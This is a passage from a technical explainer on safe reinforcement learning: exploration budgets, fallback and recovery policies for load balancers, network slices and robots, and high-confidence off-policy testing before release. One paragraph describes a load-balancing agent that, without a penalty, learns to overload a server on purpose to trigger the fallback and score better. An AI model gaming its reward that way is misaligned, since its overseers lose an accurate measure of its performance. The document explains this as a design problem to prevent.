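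Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated shop that can stock up to six items and reorders every month. The baseline earned 0.565 per month on average, and the best policy earned 0.603. CUCRL2 never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained algorithm broke it during a significant share of the first 15,000 steps. The runs lasted 70,000 steps, or more than 5,800 years of monthly orders. A load balancer makes decisions quickly enough to make runs of that length practical, but it has far more states to learn about.

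### Limiting the total loss

Under a percentage limit, the permitted loss grows as long as the learner runs. At 0.05 points per visit, it reaches 50,000 points after a million visits. In *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) instead limit the total loss so that it grows only with the logarithm of time.

The DUET algorithm begins by giving half of the decisions to a learner and half to the baseline. It keeps estimating how far each is behind the best fixed choice. If the baseline falls far behind while the learner stays within a set allowance, DUET doubles the learner's share. If the learner exceeds its allowance, DUET doubles the allowance but restarts the learner with a smaller share. The gains from each successful phase offset the possible losses of the next.

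The theoretical protection is strong. Suppose each decision picks one option with a loss between 0 and 1, and the baseline gives every option at least a 10% chance. Over a million rounds, the expected total loss exceeds the baseline's by at most 56 points.

The guarantee that the learner will improve is much weaker at this scale. With five options and losses that follow no fixed pattern, the regret bound is more than 100 million points multiplied by an unspecified constant, although no learner could lose more than a million points. The bound for stable conditions is better, but the paper's main text reports no experiments showing how quickly DUET learns in practice.

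DUET also needs three conditions:

- The baseline must already use every component of the system with some fixed probability. In a network, for example, every link must lie on some route that the baseline uses, though the baseline need not use the best route.
- The operator must accept protection in expectation at each fixed time. A single run can do worse.
- The losses may depend on the past and on the learner's probabilities, but not on the random choice it is about to make.

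A website that shows everyone the same layout fails the first condition. Hu and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary using an example with two options. The baseline always picks the first option, and the second is either slightly better or slightly worse. A learner that must lose almost nothing when the second option is worse can try that option only a few times, too few to tell whether it is better or worse. If the permitted loss is 10 points over a million rounds, the learner will miss out on at least 303 points in some case where the second option is better.

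### Where a percentage misleads

Wu, Kazerouni, Garcelon and their colleagues tested their algorithms on artificial problems or recorded ratings in which the average rewards never changed. Average rewards do change on live traffic, so a budget calculated from old averages can be wrong.

Suppose the baseline's average rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because visitors become keener to buy, while an alternative layout still earns 0.45. Under the old average, that layout uses none of the budget because it earns exactly the required amount, but it now earns 25% less than the baseline. If the baseline's average falls to 0.4 instead, the budget shrinks even when the learner plays only the baseline. Exploration may then stop just when the learner needs to find something better. An operator can detect both problems by keeping a small random group of visitors on the baseline. Conservative UCB doesn't do this,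 because it stops playing the baseline once it has found something better.

A budget that protects users well at the beginning may protect them little during a later drop, because the learner builds up a surplus while it performs well. If it earns 0.6 per visit for 100,000 visits while the requirement is 0.45, its surplus is 15,000 points. After a sudden change in conditions, it could then earn nothing for more than 33,000 visits without breaking the constraint. Resetting the budget at regular intervals would limit this, but the learner would have to build up a new surplus each time.

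As with the warfarin doses, an average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a new layout earns 0.6 from most visitors but nothing from the 2% who use screen readers, because it doesn't work with that software. The average is 0.588, well above the baseline, so the learner's budget grows despite the harm to those visitors. A separate budget for the group would protect them better, but it would fill slowly, and the first trial would come only at the group's tenth visit, after about 500 visits to the website. The operator would also have to know which groups to protect. Du and colleagues mention stricter methods that require the expected reward to stay above a set level at every step, so that good rounds can't offset bad ones.

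A 10% loss may be far too large. A load balancer that answers 99.9% of requests on time has 1,000 late answers per million. If the reward is the share of timely answers, a 10% limit allows about 101,000. To allow at most twice the usual number of late answers, the operator would have to set α to about 0.001. Exploration would then begin with one request in a thousand, and the theoretical penalty from the constraint would be 100 times higher than at 10%.

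The effect of a percentage budget also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. The load balancer described earlier had negative rewards, such as −60. Ninety per cent of −60 is −54, so the formula would require the learner to beat the baseline from the first decision. The operator would have to shift the rewards to a positive scale first, and the choice of zero would determine how much extra delay a 10% loss permits. Even with a well-chosen scale, the budget limits only total reward, not the system's state.

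## Handing control to a fallback policy

A load balancer can stay within its exploration budget while one server's queue grows out of control. To prevent this, the system needs a rule that transfers control from the learner to a trusted policy, called the fallback policy, when the system's state becomes dangerous.

Mao and colleagues compare this arrangement to training wheels, which let a rider wobble but not fall over. Their load balancer has a safety condition, a fallback policy and a penalty.

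### How training wheels work

The system tests a safety condition before each decision. Ideally the test would check whether requests are arriving faster than the servers can finish them, but the balancer can't observe this directly. Mao and colleagues use queue length instead, because some queue must eventually grow if requests arrive too fast. The condition holds while every queue is below 100 requests.

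When the condition fails, the fallback policy sends each new request to the shortest queue and makes no copies. It stays in control until every queue is empty, because if it handed back control at 99 requests, the agent could immediately push the queue over the threshold again. The fallback only needs to empty the queues from whatever state the agent left them in, even if response times are long, and the shortest-queue rule does this as long as the total load is below the servers' total capacity.

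The penalty changes what the agent learns to minimise:

sum of (elapsed time × unfinished requests) + 500 × (time under the fallback policy)

If 12 requests stay open for 5 milliseconds, the ordinary cost is 60. If the fallback is in control during that time, the cost is 2,560, as if 500 more requests were open.

Without the penalty, the agent would learn to trigger the fallback on purpose. Suppose an untrained agent choosing at random keeps 200 requests open on average, while the fallback's shortest-queue rule would keep 50. The agent gets better results if it quickly overloads one server and triggers the fallback, so it learns to do that. It can then get stuck, because a small change to its policy would only delay the handover and make its results worse. With the penalty, each millisecond of fallback control counts against the agent as 550 open requests instead of 50, so the agent does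 better by avoiding the handover.

Handovers also control how much the agent explores. A handover after a long calm period suggests that the workload has changed, so if the fallback has been inactive for 500,000 decisions, each new violation raises the weight on random choices by 1, up to a maximum of 10. The weight falls by 0.0001 per decision, so it takes 100,000 decisions to fall from the maximum to zero. Mao and colleagues set these numbers by hand and doubt that the scheme would suit other systems. However, exploration can itself cause violations, which then look like a change of workload.

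### What the theorem guarantees

A safety condition might rule out the best policy along with the dangerous ones. Mao and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the best policy for the original decision problem never visits a bad state. That policy is still the best when they change the problem, as described earlier, so that bad states bring a reward of minus infinity.

The proof begins with "doomed" states, where every action has some chance of leading to a bad state, either directly or through other doomed states. These states have a value of minus infinity. The original best policy never enters them, so its value stays the same. The change cannot raise the value of any other policy, so the original policy remains the best.

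The assumption is too strong for a queue with random arrivals, because a rare burst of requests could push the queue past 100 under any policy. No policy can then guarantee safety from any state, so every policy has a value of minus infinity and the theorem can't be used to rank them.

The working system avoids this problem by using a finite penalty, but the theorem then no longer applies exactly. The agent might accept an occasional handover, or it might be too cautious and avoid long queues that the best policy would allow. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent will find the best policy, or how badly it might perform while searching.

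### The test with three workload changes

Mao and colleagues tested the design in a simulator with ten servers of different speeds. They changed the workload three times without warning while the agent kept learning. They first increased the proportion of small requests, then doubled the request rate, and finally shuffled the servers' speeds.

Each change in workload triggered the fallback policy, which kept the longest queue below 300 and response times below the 100-millisecond target. The agent then settled on a new policy for each workload.

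Without the fallback policy, the agent's performance collapsed within the first 1% of the run. The agent with the fallback also violated the safety condition regularly during that period, but its response times "rarely" exceeded the target, according to an appendix to the paper. The fallback's early protection was therefore good but not perfect.

Once the agent had adapted, its response times were 9.8% shorter than those of the best fixed rule on one workload and 11.5% shorter on another. The fixed rules used timeouts of 5 or 50 milliseconds, the shortest and longest available to the agent, so a well-chosen timeout between them might have made the difference smaller. The fallback did badly on the slowest requests because it never sends copies. Using it permanently would keep the system stable but give up the agent's shorter response times.

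### Handing over before a violation

Training wheels switch to the fallback policy once a queue is already long. When a service-level agreement sets an average over a whole day, the system can switch earlier by predicting whether the day will end within the limit. Liu, Choi and Han (2021) built such a system for mobile networks in *OnSlicing* and ran it on a small testbed.

A mobile operator can divide its network into slices, each with its own share of radio bandwidth, link capacity and computing power. The testbed had three:

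- an augmented-reality app that needed answers within 500 milliseconds
- a video stream that needed 30 frames per second
- a remote-control service that needed 99.999% reliable radio transmission

Each slice has its own agent, which sets the slice's resources every 15 minutes. The agent's reward is the negative of the resources it uses, so without a constraint it would get the highest reward by giving the service as few resources as possible.

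The system measures poor service as a cost. A video stream that runs at 20 frames per second instead of 30 has a cost of 1 − 20/30, or 0.33. A service that meets its standard has a cost of zero. The average of the day's 96 costs may not exceed 5%, so they may add up to at most 4.8.

Before an agent goes live, it learns to imitate a rule-based policy from records of that policy's decisions. An agent that started from scratch used more resources and caused more violations than the rule-based policy until about its 20,000th decision.

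The agent also pays a penalty for poor service, and the weight of that penalty adapts:

new weight = old weight + step size × (average cost − 0.05)

The weight adjusts to the average cost, so the operator doesn't have to guess the right value in advance. With a step size of 10, an average cost of 8% raises the weight by 0.3, and an average of 3% lowers it by 0.2, though never below zero. With a fixed weight, a learner's violation rate at times exceeded 30%, while the rules caused no violations.

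The last protection is the handover. A separate neural network predicts how much cost the rules would add if they ran the slice for the rest of the day. It gives a mean and a standard deviation. The rules take over until the end of the day as soon as

cost so far + predicted mean + η × standard deviation ≥ 4.8

where η sets how cautious the system is. Suppose η is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Shortly after noon, the agent allocates too little bandwidth and the video falls to 20 frames per second.

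| | 12:00 | 12:15 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 3.20 | 3.53 |
| Predicted cost of the rules for the rest of the day | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Margin for uncertainty | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 4.60 | 4.91 |
| Who takes control | Agent | Rules |

Under the rules, the day should end with a cost of about 4.51, which leaves some room for bad luck. Without the margin, the agent would have kept control, because 4.51 is below 4.8. A system that switched to the rules only when the cost so far reached 4.8 would act too late, because any further cost would break the agreement.

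Liu and colleagues tested what each part of the handover contributes during online learning:

| Version | Average violations | Average resource use |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.06% | 29.1% |
| Fallback without prediction | 0.33% | 30.8% |
| No fallback | 2.94% | 29.6% |
| Fallback with large random errors in the prediction | 1.03% | 52.9% |

Even the version with no fallback had far fewer violations (2.94%) than the learner with a fixed penalty (30%), probably because it still imitated the rules and adapted its penalty. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since 2.94% is an average over the whole learning period, while the other learner seems to have reached 30% only at times. With a poor predictor, the agent had three times as many violations as the version without prediction and used about as many resources as the rules alone.

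After online learning, OnSlicing used 20.2% of the available resources, 61.3% less than the rules, which used 52.2%. It caused no violations in that test. During learning, the saving was closer to 44%. The size of the saving also depends on how good the rules were, and they adjusted only two or three settings for each service, while the agents adjusted ten.

A fallback didn't protect every learner on this testbed. Liu and colleagues adapted Zhang and colleagues' video-call controller, which learns from scratch and has a rule as a backup. The adapted controller's violation rate was still 15.4% after online learning. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the inefficiency of learning from scratch, weak handling of constraints and poor coordination between the agents.

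The method could be much slower in practice than on the testbed, which compressed each 15-minute interval into about five seconds. The agents usually needed fewer than 100,000 decisions to finish learning, but 100,000 decisions would take almost three years at one every 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues expect learning to take weeks or months, and suggest that agents could learn faster by sharing what they learn. Mao and colleagues recommend online adaptation mainly for systems that make decisions very frequently, such as load balancers.

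### Learned recovery policies for robots

A robot that is losing its balance needs skilled movements to avoid falling, and a simple rule may not provide them. Researchers therefore often train a second policy, called a recovery policy, for this task.

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots with this kind of fallback. The recovery policy takes over whenever the robot's height and tilt move too far from an upright stance. The permitted distance starts small and grows during training.

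The table compares SafeExplorer with a version of PPO, the training method described earlier, that has no fallback. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in two dimensions, Ant has four legs, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot.

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy | Reduction without those falls | Reduction with them |
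|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

Most of the apparent benefit for Ant and Go1 disappears when the count includes the falls in recovery training. Whether those falls matter depends on where the training takes place, since falls in a simulator damage nothing. A team can also reuse the same recovery policy for many later training runs. If ten Ant runs shared one recovery policy, total falls would drop by a factor of about 14.

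SafeExplorer also did better than methods that rely on a penalty alone, but mainly in reward. Daneshmand and colleagues tested two learners with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode and no fallback. One of them, CPO, fell 17 times on HalfCheetah and 838 times on Ant, far less often than SafeExplorer if falls during recovery training are included. However, SafeExplorer earned more than twice as much reward as CPO on Ant. On Go1, CPO still fell in almost every episode at the end of training, about 19 times its limit. A penalty therefore can't replace a fallback on a difficult task, even with an explicit limit.

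A poor recovery policy can do more harm than having none. To show this, Daneshmand and colleagues tested recovery policies on a fourth robot, Walker2D, from 200 positions in which it was about to fall. They call the share of falls that a policy prevents its catch rate. They then trained agents with the same settings but different recovery policies:

| Recovery policy | Falls during training | Reward |
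|---|---|---|
| 97% catch rate | 9,634 | 636 |
| None | 37,954 | 848 |
| 72% catch rate | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% catch rate | 115,608 | 30 |

With the 72% policy, the robot fell about once every 67 steps, compared with once every 210 steps without a fallback. The agent learned almost nothing, probably because it kept leaving the safe region and handing control to a policy that often failed, so it had little chance to learn to stay upright by itself. The best recovery policy cut falls by a factor of 3.9 but reduced the reward by 25%.

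The recovery policies' catch rates predicted these results, but their training scores didn't. An operator can measure the catch rate before online learning begins. The test has to start from the states in which the agent will hand over control, because a policy that performs well in ordinary conditions may fail from those states.

These robots existed only in simulation. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a real robot arm in *Failure-Aware RL*. They trained a model to predict whether the agent's next few actions would lead to a failure that needed a person to intervene, such as breaking an object. If the predicted risk is too high, a recovery policy chooses the action instead.

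A person first spent 30 to 60 minutes per task guiding the arm through examples of success, recovery and failure. The arm then practised three tasks for 50 episodes each: pushing a supposedly fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a decorative flower that someone kept moving, and kicking a ball towards a target on uneven turf. The system reduced failures by an average of 73.1% compared with the same learning method without protection.

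Li and colleagues also report an average performance gain of 11.3%. Their scores show that this is how much the protected agent improved over its own starting level. The unprotected agent improved by about 15%, though from a lower starting level on every task. The protected agent had the higher final score on two of the three tasks, but the scores varied widely. The robot tests are therefore better evidence of fewer failures than of faster learning.

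In four simulated tasks, the average reduction in failures was smaller, at 43.6%. Even with protection, 879 to 3,393 episodes per task ended in failure over a million steps. As in OnSlicing, the quality of the prediction mattered. Replacing the predictive model with a simpler estimate of risk increased failures by 92% in the simulated ball task.

### When the learner does worse than the fallback

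Mao and colleagues claim that an agent with training wheels "never performs worse than the safe fallback policy". Their design doesn't guarantee this, because the safety condition checks only whether a queue has reached 100. If the shortest-queue rule would keep every queue at about 10 requests and the agent keeps them at about 60, requests wait roughly six times as long, yet the fallback never takes over. An operator who also wants to limit lost performance needs a separate constraint, such as an exploration budget.

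Even if the claim covers only safety, it depends on several conditions.

The safety condition must fail early enough for the fallback to act. In the load-balancer test, a queue could approach 300 requests after crossing the threshold of 100. Suppose a queue of 500 is dangerous and a badly behaved agent can make it grow by 80 requests a second. If detecting the problem and handing over control takes four seconds, the queue can grow by 320 in that time, so the threshold must be below 180. The handover in OnSlicing was also sometimes late, because its predictor hadn't encountered similar situations. In one case, the video service had a spike in violations before the rules took over.

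The condition must also detect every important kind of failure. Daneshmand and colleagues first combined Walker2D's height and tilt into a single measure of its distance from an upright stance. A robot that sank without tilting counted as fallen at a distance of about 0.55. Once the permitted distance grew past that value during training, the recovery policy never took over in such falls. In tests with this measure, 61% of falls happened in episodes where the recovery policy was never used. Even the recovery policy with a 97% catch rate barely reduced the total number of falls. They solved much of the problem by rescaling height and tilt so that either kind of fall happened at a distance of about 1.

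The fallback must be able to recover from the states it inherits. The shortest-queue rule can't do this if requests arrive faster than the servers can process them. Retries can cause this overload, as in the metastable failures described earlier. The fallback can stop the balancer from sending its own copies of requests, but it can't stop users' programs from retrying. The system may then need another measure, such as rejecting some requests.

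The fallback may also have to stay available after training. When training ended, the recovery policy still controlled Go1 about 5% of the time, and the agent's reward was about 11% lower without it. Walker2D's reward fell from 636 to 260 without its recovery policy. HalfCheetah and Ant no longer depended on theirs. Operators therefore need to test an agent with the fallback switched off, preferably in a simulator, before removing it. If the fallback stays, they need to keep checking that it works as conditions change.

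Some tasks have no safe fallback. Mao and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example. Daneshmand and colleagues suggest that an emergency stop might serve as a safe fallback, but they haven't tested it, and a car that stops in a fast lane can cause a crash.

### Learning when the fallback is in control

These agents learn from the results of their own actions, which creates a problem when the fallback acts for them. If an agent tips a robot over and the recovery policy saves it, training could treat the saving movements as the agent's own and credit it for actions it might never have chosen. In the SafeExplorer experiments, a version with this flaw had 11 times as many falls as the full method on HalfCheetah, 5.2 times as many on Ant and 3.4 times as many on Go1.

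The load balancer and OnSlicing discard the data from the fallback's actions. This avoids crediting the agent with results the fallback produced, but it slows learning. If the fallback is in control 60% of the time after a workload change, the agent needs two and a half times as long to collect the same amount of experience. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their system can waste a large share of its data just when the agent needs to adapt.

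The remaining data may also be unbalanced. In OnSlicing, once the rules take over, they keep control until the end of the day, so an agent that often hands over at noon gets little practice with evening traffic. It also gets no practice in situations that only the fallback handles. Hamadanian and colleagues solved this for video streaming by using false readings of the stored video, but most systems are harder to imitate.

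Discarding the data recorded after a handover would make the agent appear to use no resources for the rest of the day, so a bad decision just before the handover could look efficient. To judge that last action, OnSlicing adds an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned if it had stayed in control.

SafeExplorer discards less because it judges the agent's earlier actions by everything that followed, including the recovery. It doesn't adjust the policy as if the agent had chosen the recovery actions. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve the combined performance of the agent and its recovery policy. The estimate is unbiased because changing the agent's weights doesn't change what the recovery policy does in a given state.

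This method also discourages handovers, but it doesn't need a penalty like the 500 in the load balancer. The agent earns no reward during a recovery, and each step's reward counts for 1% less than the previous step's. A 50-step recovery therefore reduces the value of all later rewards by about 40%. Recoveries on Ant lasted 159 steps on average, which corresponds to a reduction of about 80%.

The agent still has to learn what to do in dangerous states. SafeExplorer trains it to imitate the recovery policy there, but only when the recovery succeeds. This mattered most on Ant, whose recovery policy often failed. With selective imitation, the agent reached the target score in all ten runs, while each version without it did so in at most two. In one closely examined pair of runs, the recovery policy succeeded after 91% of handovers with selective imitation and 70% without it. The agent had apparently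 learned to avoid states that the recovery policy couldn't handle.

Failure-Aware RL instead keeps the recovery actions in training as replacements for the risky actions the agent proposed. Li and colleagues argue that this helps the agent as long as the recovery actions are usually safe and lead to better results than the risky ones. That is plausible for their robot arm, because its recovery policy came from human demonstrations. Neither paper compares its method directly with the other's. When a recovery policy often fails, SafeExplorer's approach is probably safer, because the agent doesn't learn to copy the failures.

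## Testing a new policy before it takes over traffic

An operator can change the policy in steps instead of having a fallback policy supervise the learner at every decision. A fixed policy serves the traffic while the system records what happens. The learner trains on those records and produces a new policy, which the operator releases only if a test shows that it is good enough. The released policy then stays fixed until another one passes, because a policy that kept learning would no longer be the one that was tested.

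The difficulty is judging a policy that has never served anyone.

### Judging one policy from another policy's records

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a method that lets the operator choose a required level of performance and an accepted probability of error, such as 5%. The method either returns a new policy or reports that it found none. The probability that it returns a policy below the required level is at most the accepted probability of error.

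The method reweights old results. Each one counts in proportion to how much more often the new policy would take the same action:

weight = probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old policy

Suppose a website shows layout A to a random 80% of visitors and layout B to the other 20%. A visit earns 1 point if the visitor buys something and 0 otherwise. A proposed policy would reverse the two shares. The records cover 100 visits:

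| Layout | Visits | Purchases | Weight | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 48 |

The weighted points add up to 58, so the new policy should earn about 0.58 per visit. The old one earned 0.52. But 48 of the 58 points come from only 12 purchases, and one purchase more or less on layout B would move the estimate by 0.04. The method therefore calculates a lower confidence bound. In its simplest version, this is

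bound = estimate − 1.66 × s / √n

where n is the number of visits, s is the standard deviation of the weighted results (1.27 here), and 1.66 is the multiplier for 95% confidence with 100 results. The bound is 0.58 − 0.21 = 0.37. That is below 0.52, so the operator keeps the old policy. If the proportions stayed the same, the bound would reach 0.52 after about 1,200 visits.

This version assumes that the average of the weighted results follows a bell curve, but a few very large weights can make that assumption false. A stricter version caps large results and doesn't need the assumption. In the example, it gives a bound of 0.05 at best after 100 visits and needs about 4,400 visits to reach 0.52. A third version, the bootstrap, resamples the records 2,000 times to see how much the average varies. Thomas and colleagues compared all three on artificial data with a few very large values, allowing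 a 5% error rate. The strict bound was never wrong, and the bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time. The first version's error rate started below 5% and rose toward it as the data grew.

The guarantee applies to the threshold the operator sets, which in the experiments was an estimate of the old policy's performance. If that estimate is too low, a new policy can pass the test and still be worse than the old one. In the example, the 0.52 estimate has a standard error of 0.05.

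### Testing many candidates

A learner may consider thousands of policies. If it tested them all on the same records, a bad one would probably pass by luck. Testing even two candidates can raise a 5% error rate to 10%. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the records to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split to language models.

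Each additional test adds to the risk of accepting a bad policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* claimed that the chance of ever accepting one was at most twice the error rate of a single test. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to the error rate multiplied by the number of rounds. At 5% per round, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. An operator who tests a new policy every week and wants at most a 5% chance of error over a year must allow only about 0.1% per test. In the website example, that takes roughly three and a half times as many visits as a test at 5%.

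The method did well in simulation. In one task, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strict version needed 900 recorded attempts to find a safe improvement, or 400 when the researchers also limited how far the candidate could move from the old policy. All the versions made mistakes in fewer than 0.6% of cases on this task, and made none on a small maze or an advertising task based on a large company's data.

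Repeated releases also helped the learner. With the two less strict versions, they produced policies that scored between 0.7 and 0.86 after 200 attempts on the hill, compared with about 0.6 for a single release from the same amount of data. Each better policy collects records that help judge still better ones. However, repeated releases reuse test records that have already influenced the choice of candidates, so the guarantee is only approximate after the first change of policy.

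The method assumes that the future will resemble the records, which is a more serious limit for live traffic because workloads change. Operators can limit the method to recent records, but having fewer records lowers the bound.

In *Hi-CoLA*, Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026) apply the strict bound to buses that may leave their route to pick up passengers. Calculating the bound for every candidate policy is slow, so they train a neural network to predict it and then adjust the policy to raise the prediction. A predicted bound is not a guarantee, so an operator would still need a final test on fresh records. They tested the method in a traffic simulation of a Chicago route.

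### Long sequences and unrecorded actions

The website example has one decision per visit. When a policy makes many decisions in a row, the weight for the whole sequence is the product of the weights for each decision, so small differences compound.

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. The weight for each decision is then 1.2 or 0.8. The table shows what happens to the product of these weights over a sequence of decisions. The last column gives the number of recorded sequences needed for a standard error of 0.05 if every sequence earns 1 point.

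| Decisions in a row | Typical weight | Variance of the weight | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 192 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 49.5 | 19,800 |
| 300 | 0.002 | 129,000 | 52 million |

The average weight is always 1, but after 300 decisions nearly every sequence has a weight close to zero and a very small number have enormous weights. As a result, an estimate from a few thousand sequences will usually be far too low. The request proxy described earlier makes 300 decisions in two and a half minutes.

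*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) derives the same exponential growth for a simple system, and *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves it under mild conditions. A common correction is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sequences, but the data needed can still double with each extra decision, according to *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017). In the experiments of *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020), the strict bound of Thomas and colleagues stayed near zero. According to the paper, a tight bound can require 10 million sequences.

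Reweighting cannot supply results for actions that the old policy never takes. Suppose the website has only ever shown layout A, which earns 0.5, and the new policy would show an untried layout to half of its visitors. The records contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the visitors who would still see layout A and nothing for the others. The estimate is 0.25 however good the untried layout is, so the new policy fails the test. This error is safe, but it blocks the new policy even when the untried layout is better. A shortest-queue baseline has the same drawback, because it always picks the same server in a given situation.

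Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, measured this problem in a simulated film service with 800 old films and 200 new ones. Ordinary methods for learning from records estimated the new films' value from features such as genre, and sometimes produced policies much worse than the old one. A method that required the lower bound on a new policy's performance to reach 95% of the old policy's performance almost always met this requirement but hardly ever recommended a new film. Kiyohara and colleagues propose relaxing the requirement over several releases, using the margin that earlier releases have built up. Much like an exploration budget, this lets the service show new films to some users, which it must do before it can judge those films.

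### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

A test on a whole policy can reject it because of a few uncertain choices. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) avoids this by changing the baseline only where the records contain enough evidence. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the best estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

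Take an invented load balancer with a threshold of 20. In one state, its records look like this:

| Timeout | Baseline's share | Times recorded | Estimated value | New share | New share, looser version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 5% | 6 | 95 | 5% | 5% |
| 30 ms | 55% | 66 | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 ms | 30% | 36 | 85 | 85% | 95% |
| No duplicate | 10% | 12 | 60 | 10% | 0% |

Based on six results, an ordinary learner would always choose the 3-millisecond timeout, while SPIBB keeps the probability of choosing it at the baseline's 5%. The looser version of SPIBB may use an action with few recorded results less often than the baseline did, but never more often, so it drops the last option. This version has no formal guarantee, although it was usually the safer of the two versions in the experiments.

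The formal guarantee builds on an earlier result. With probability 1 − δ, the policy that looks best in the records is within ζ of the truly best one if every action appears in every state at least this many times:

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)

Here V is the largest possible total reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. For a maze with 25 squares, 4 actions, a top reward of 1 and γ = 0.95, a 95% guarantee of being within 0.1 points requires about 8 million examples of each action in each square. SPIBB extends the result to records in which some of these counts fall short.

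Laroche and colleagues used thresholds of 20 or lower, so the evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical settings comes from their experiments. They generated 100,000 sets of records in such a maze and trained a policy on each. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the records held only one or two examples of them. Averaged over its worst 1% of runs, the looser version of SPIBB still beat the baseline. A rival method that penalises rarely recorded actions matched its average over all runs but had some disastrous runs on small datasets.

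SPIBB helps most when the baseline is already good. When the baseline was poor, ordinary learning was safe and improved faster, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. SPIBB handles long sequences better than reweighting does because its possible error grows in proportion to the planning horizon, while reweighting's grows exponentially.

Counting is harder when states are continuous, since the same state may never occur twice. In a simulated helicopter task, SPIBB counted similar states as partial matches. It beat the baseline on average, and with thresholds of 8 or more, it also beat the baseline in the worst 10% of runs. An ordinary neural-network learner did much worse than the baseline. But SPIBB's users have to decide which states are similar, and a poor choice could make scarce data look plentiful. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces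 the amount of data needed by using known relationships between parts of the system.

### Releasing several policies that pass

Reweighting favours candidates that resemble the policy already in service. In the website example, a candidate that shows layout A to 70% of visitors has weights of 0.875 and 1.5. Its bound of 0.44 is higher than the 0.37 for the candidate that differs more from the current policy, even though its estimate is lower (0.53 against 0.58). A learner that releases one policy at a time may therefore move in small steps and never collect the data that would support a larger change.

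Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, release several policies at once. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Divide the traffic equally among the policies in service and record the results.
2. Train one candidate on all the training records and others on random resamples of them, so that the candidates differ.
3. Test every candidate on separate records, using the simple version of the bound and a correction for testing many at once.
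4. Put all the candidates that pass into service. If none passes, keep the current ones.

The variety comes from differences between tested policies, so the learner doesn't need to add untested random actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, giving these policies equal shares of traffic is the best way to make the estimates of future candidates similarly precise. The average variance is the same as with one policy, so equal shares spread precision more evenly without increasing it overall.

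The method was compared with releasing a single policy in three simulations: a small grid, the car on a hill, and Acrobot, in which a two-link arm must swing itself upwards. The method's total reward over the learning period was 11.7% higher on the grid, 5.3% for the car and 3.1% for Acrobot. On the grid, it found an optimal policy after 16 rounds on average instead of 22, which saved 240 attempts. It succeeded in all 50 runs, whereas the single-policy method failed in five. Fewer than 5% of the policies it declared safe were below the required level.

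The gains were smallest in the two tasks where candidates had to copy 90% of an earlier policy's behaviour to pass the test. Cohen and colleagues also expect little benefit where there is only one good way to do a task, or once the policies are nearly optimal. The correction for multiple tests controls the expected share of bad policies among those that pass, not the chance that any bad policy passes. So over many rounds a few will probably get through, although each serves only part of the traffic.

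### Exploring close to the existing bid

Releasing only tested policies limits the learner to actions that some earlier policy took. An advertising system at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, also allowed small untested changes to a trusted policy's actions. *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Huo and colleagues, 2022) describes this method, called SORL.

An agent bids for advertising space on behalf of one advertiser, which has a fixed budget. The reward is the total value of the space it wins. The method assumes that this total changes smoothly with the bid. Moving one bid by 1 unit, and following the usual policy afterwards, changes the expected total by at most some constant, L. If the agent explores in only some of the day's bidding periods, then, ignoring discounting, it can safely move each bid by up to

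permitted loss / (L × number of periods with exploration)

Suppose the existing policy wins space worth 1,000 points a day and the operator will accept a loss of 5%, or 50 points. If L is 10 and the agent explores in five periods, it may bid up to 1 unit above or below the existing bid. If it explores in ten periods, the limit falls to half a unit.

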